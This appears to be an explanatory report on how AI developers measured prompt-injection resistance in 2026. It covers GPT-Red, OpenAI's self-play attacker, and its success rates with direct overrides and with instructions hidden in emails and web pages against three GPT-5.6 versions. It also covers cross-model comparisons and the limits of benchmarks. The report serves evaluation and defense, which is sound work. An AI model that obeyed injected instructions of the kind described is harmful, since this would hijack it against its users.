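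OpenAI trained its automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other or with copies of themselves. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers results that OpenAI published in August 2026 for three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. When GPT-Red acted as the user and tried to override the model's instructions, it succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol. When it hid instructions in emails, web pages and other content, its average success rate was 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Reporting only the direct attacks would have made Sol look about 75 times safer.

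Sol's 3.77% is about nine times Fable 5's 0.41%, but the two rates can't be compared directly because the attackers were different programs and Anthropic's figure covers only coding, where its models had already done unusually well. OpenAI's figure is an average over attempts in its own test environments, and TechRepublic warns that it is not the probability of a breach in a real product.

Results for a single model can differ even more. In the public competition, 8.5% of all attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro worked. The search by Nasr and colleagues eventually found a working attack in 100% of its cases against the same model with no defense. Besides measuring success per attempt rather than per case, the competition used different tasks and required concealment in most scenarios.

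Developers kept testing for prompt injection through 2026. Anthropic included it in the safety tests for Claude Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September. The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a separate section on prompt injection, as the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows.

OpenAI became more cautious about interpreting its alignment tests, which look for harmful behavior by the model itself. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Opus 4.6's results in February had illustrated the same point for prompt injection, as no attacks succeeded in coding but many did on a graphical interface.

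Developers still feature standard benchmarks prominently in these reports. In the summary of its June 2026 card, Anthropic highlights that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Anthropic also based its claim of better resistance for Claude Sonnet 5 partly on a new benchmark. An outside benchmark lets readers compare models under the same conditions, which the developers' own tests do not. But if the benchmark consists of stored attacks, like the set from the public competition, a record low score may only mean that the attacks were written for older models.
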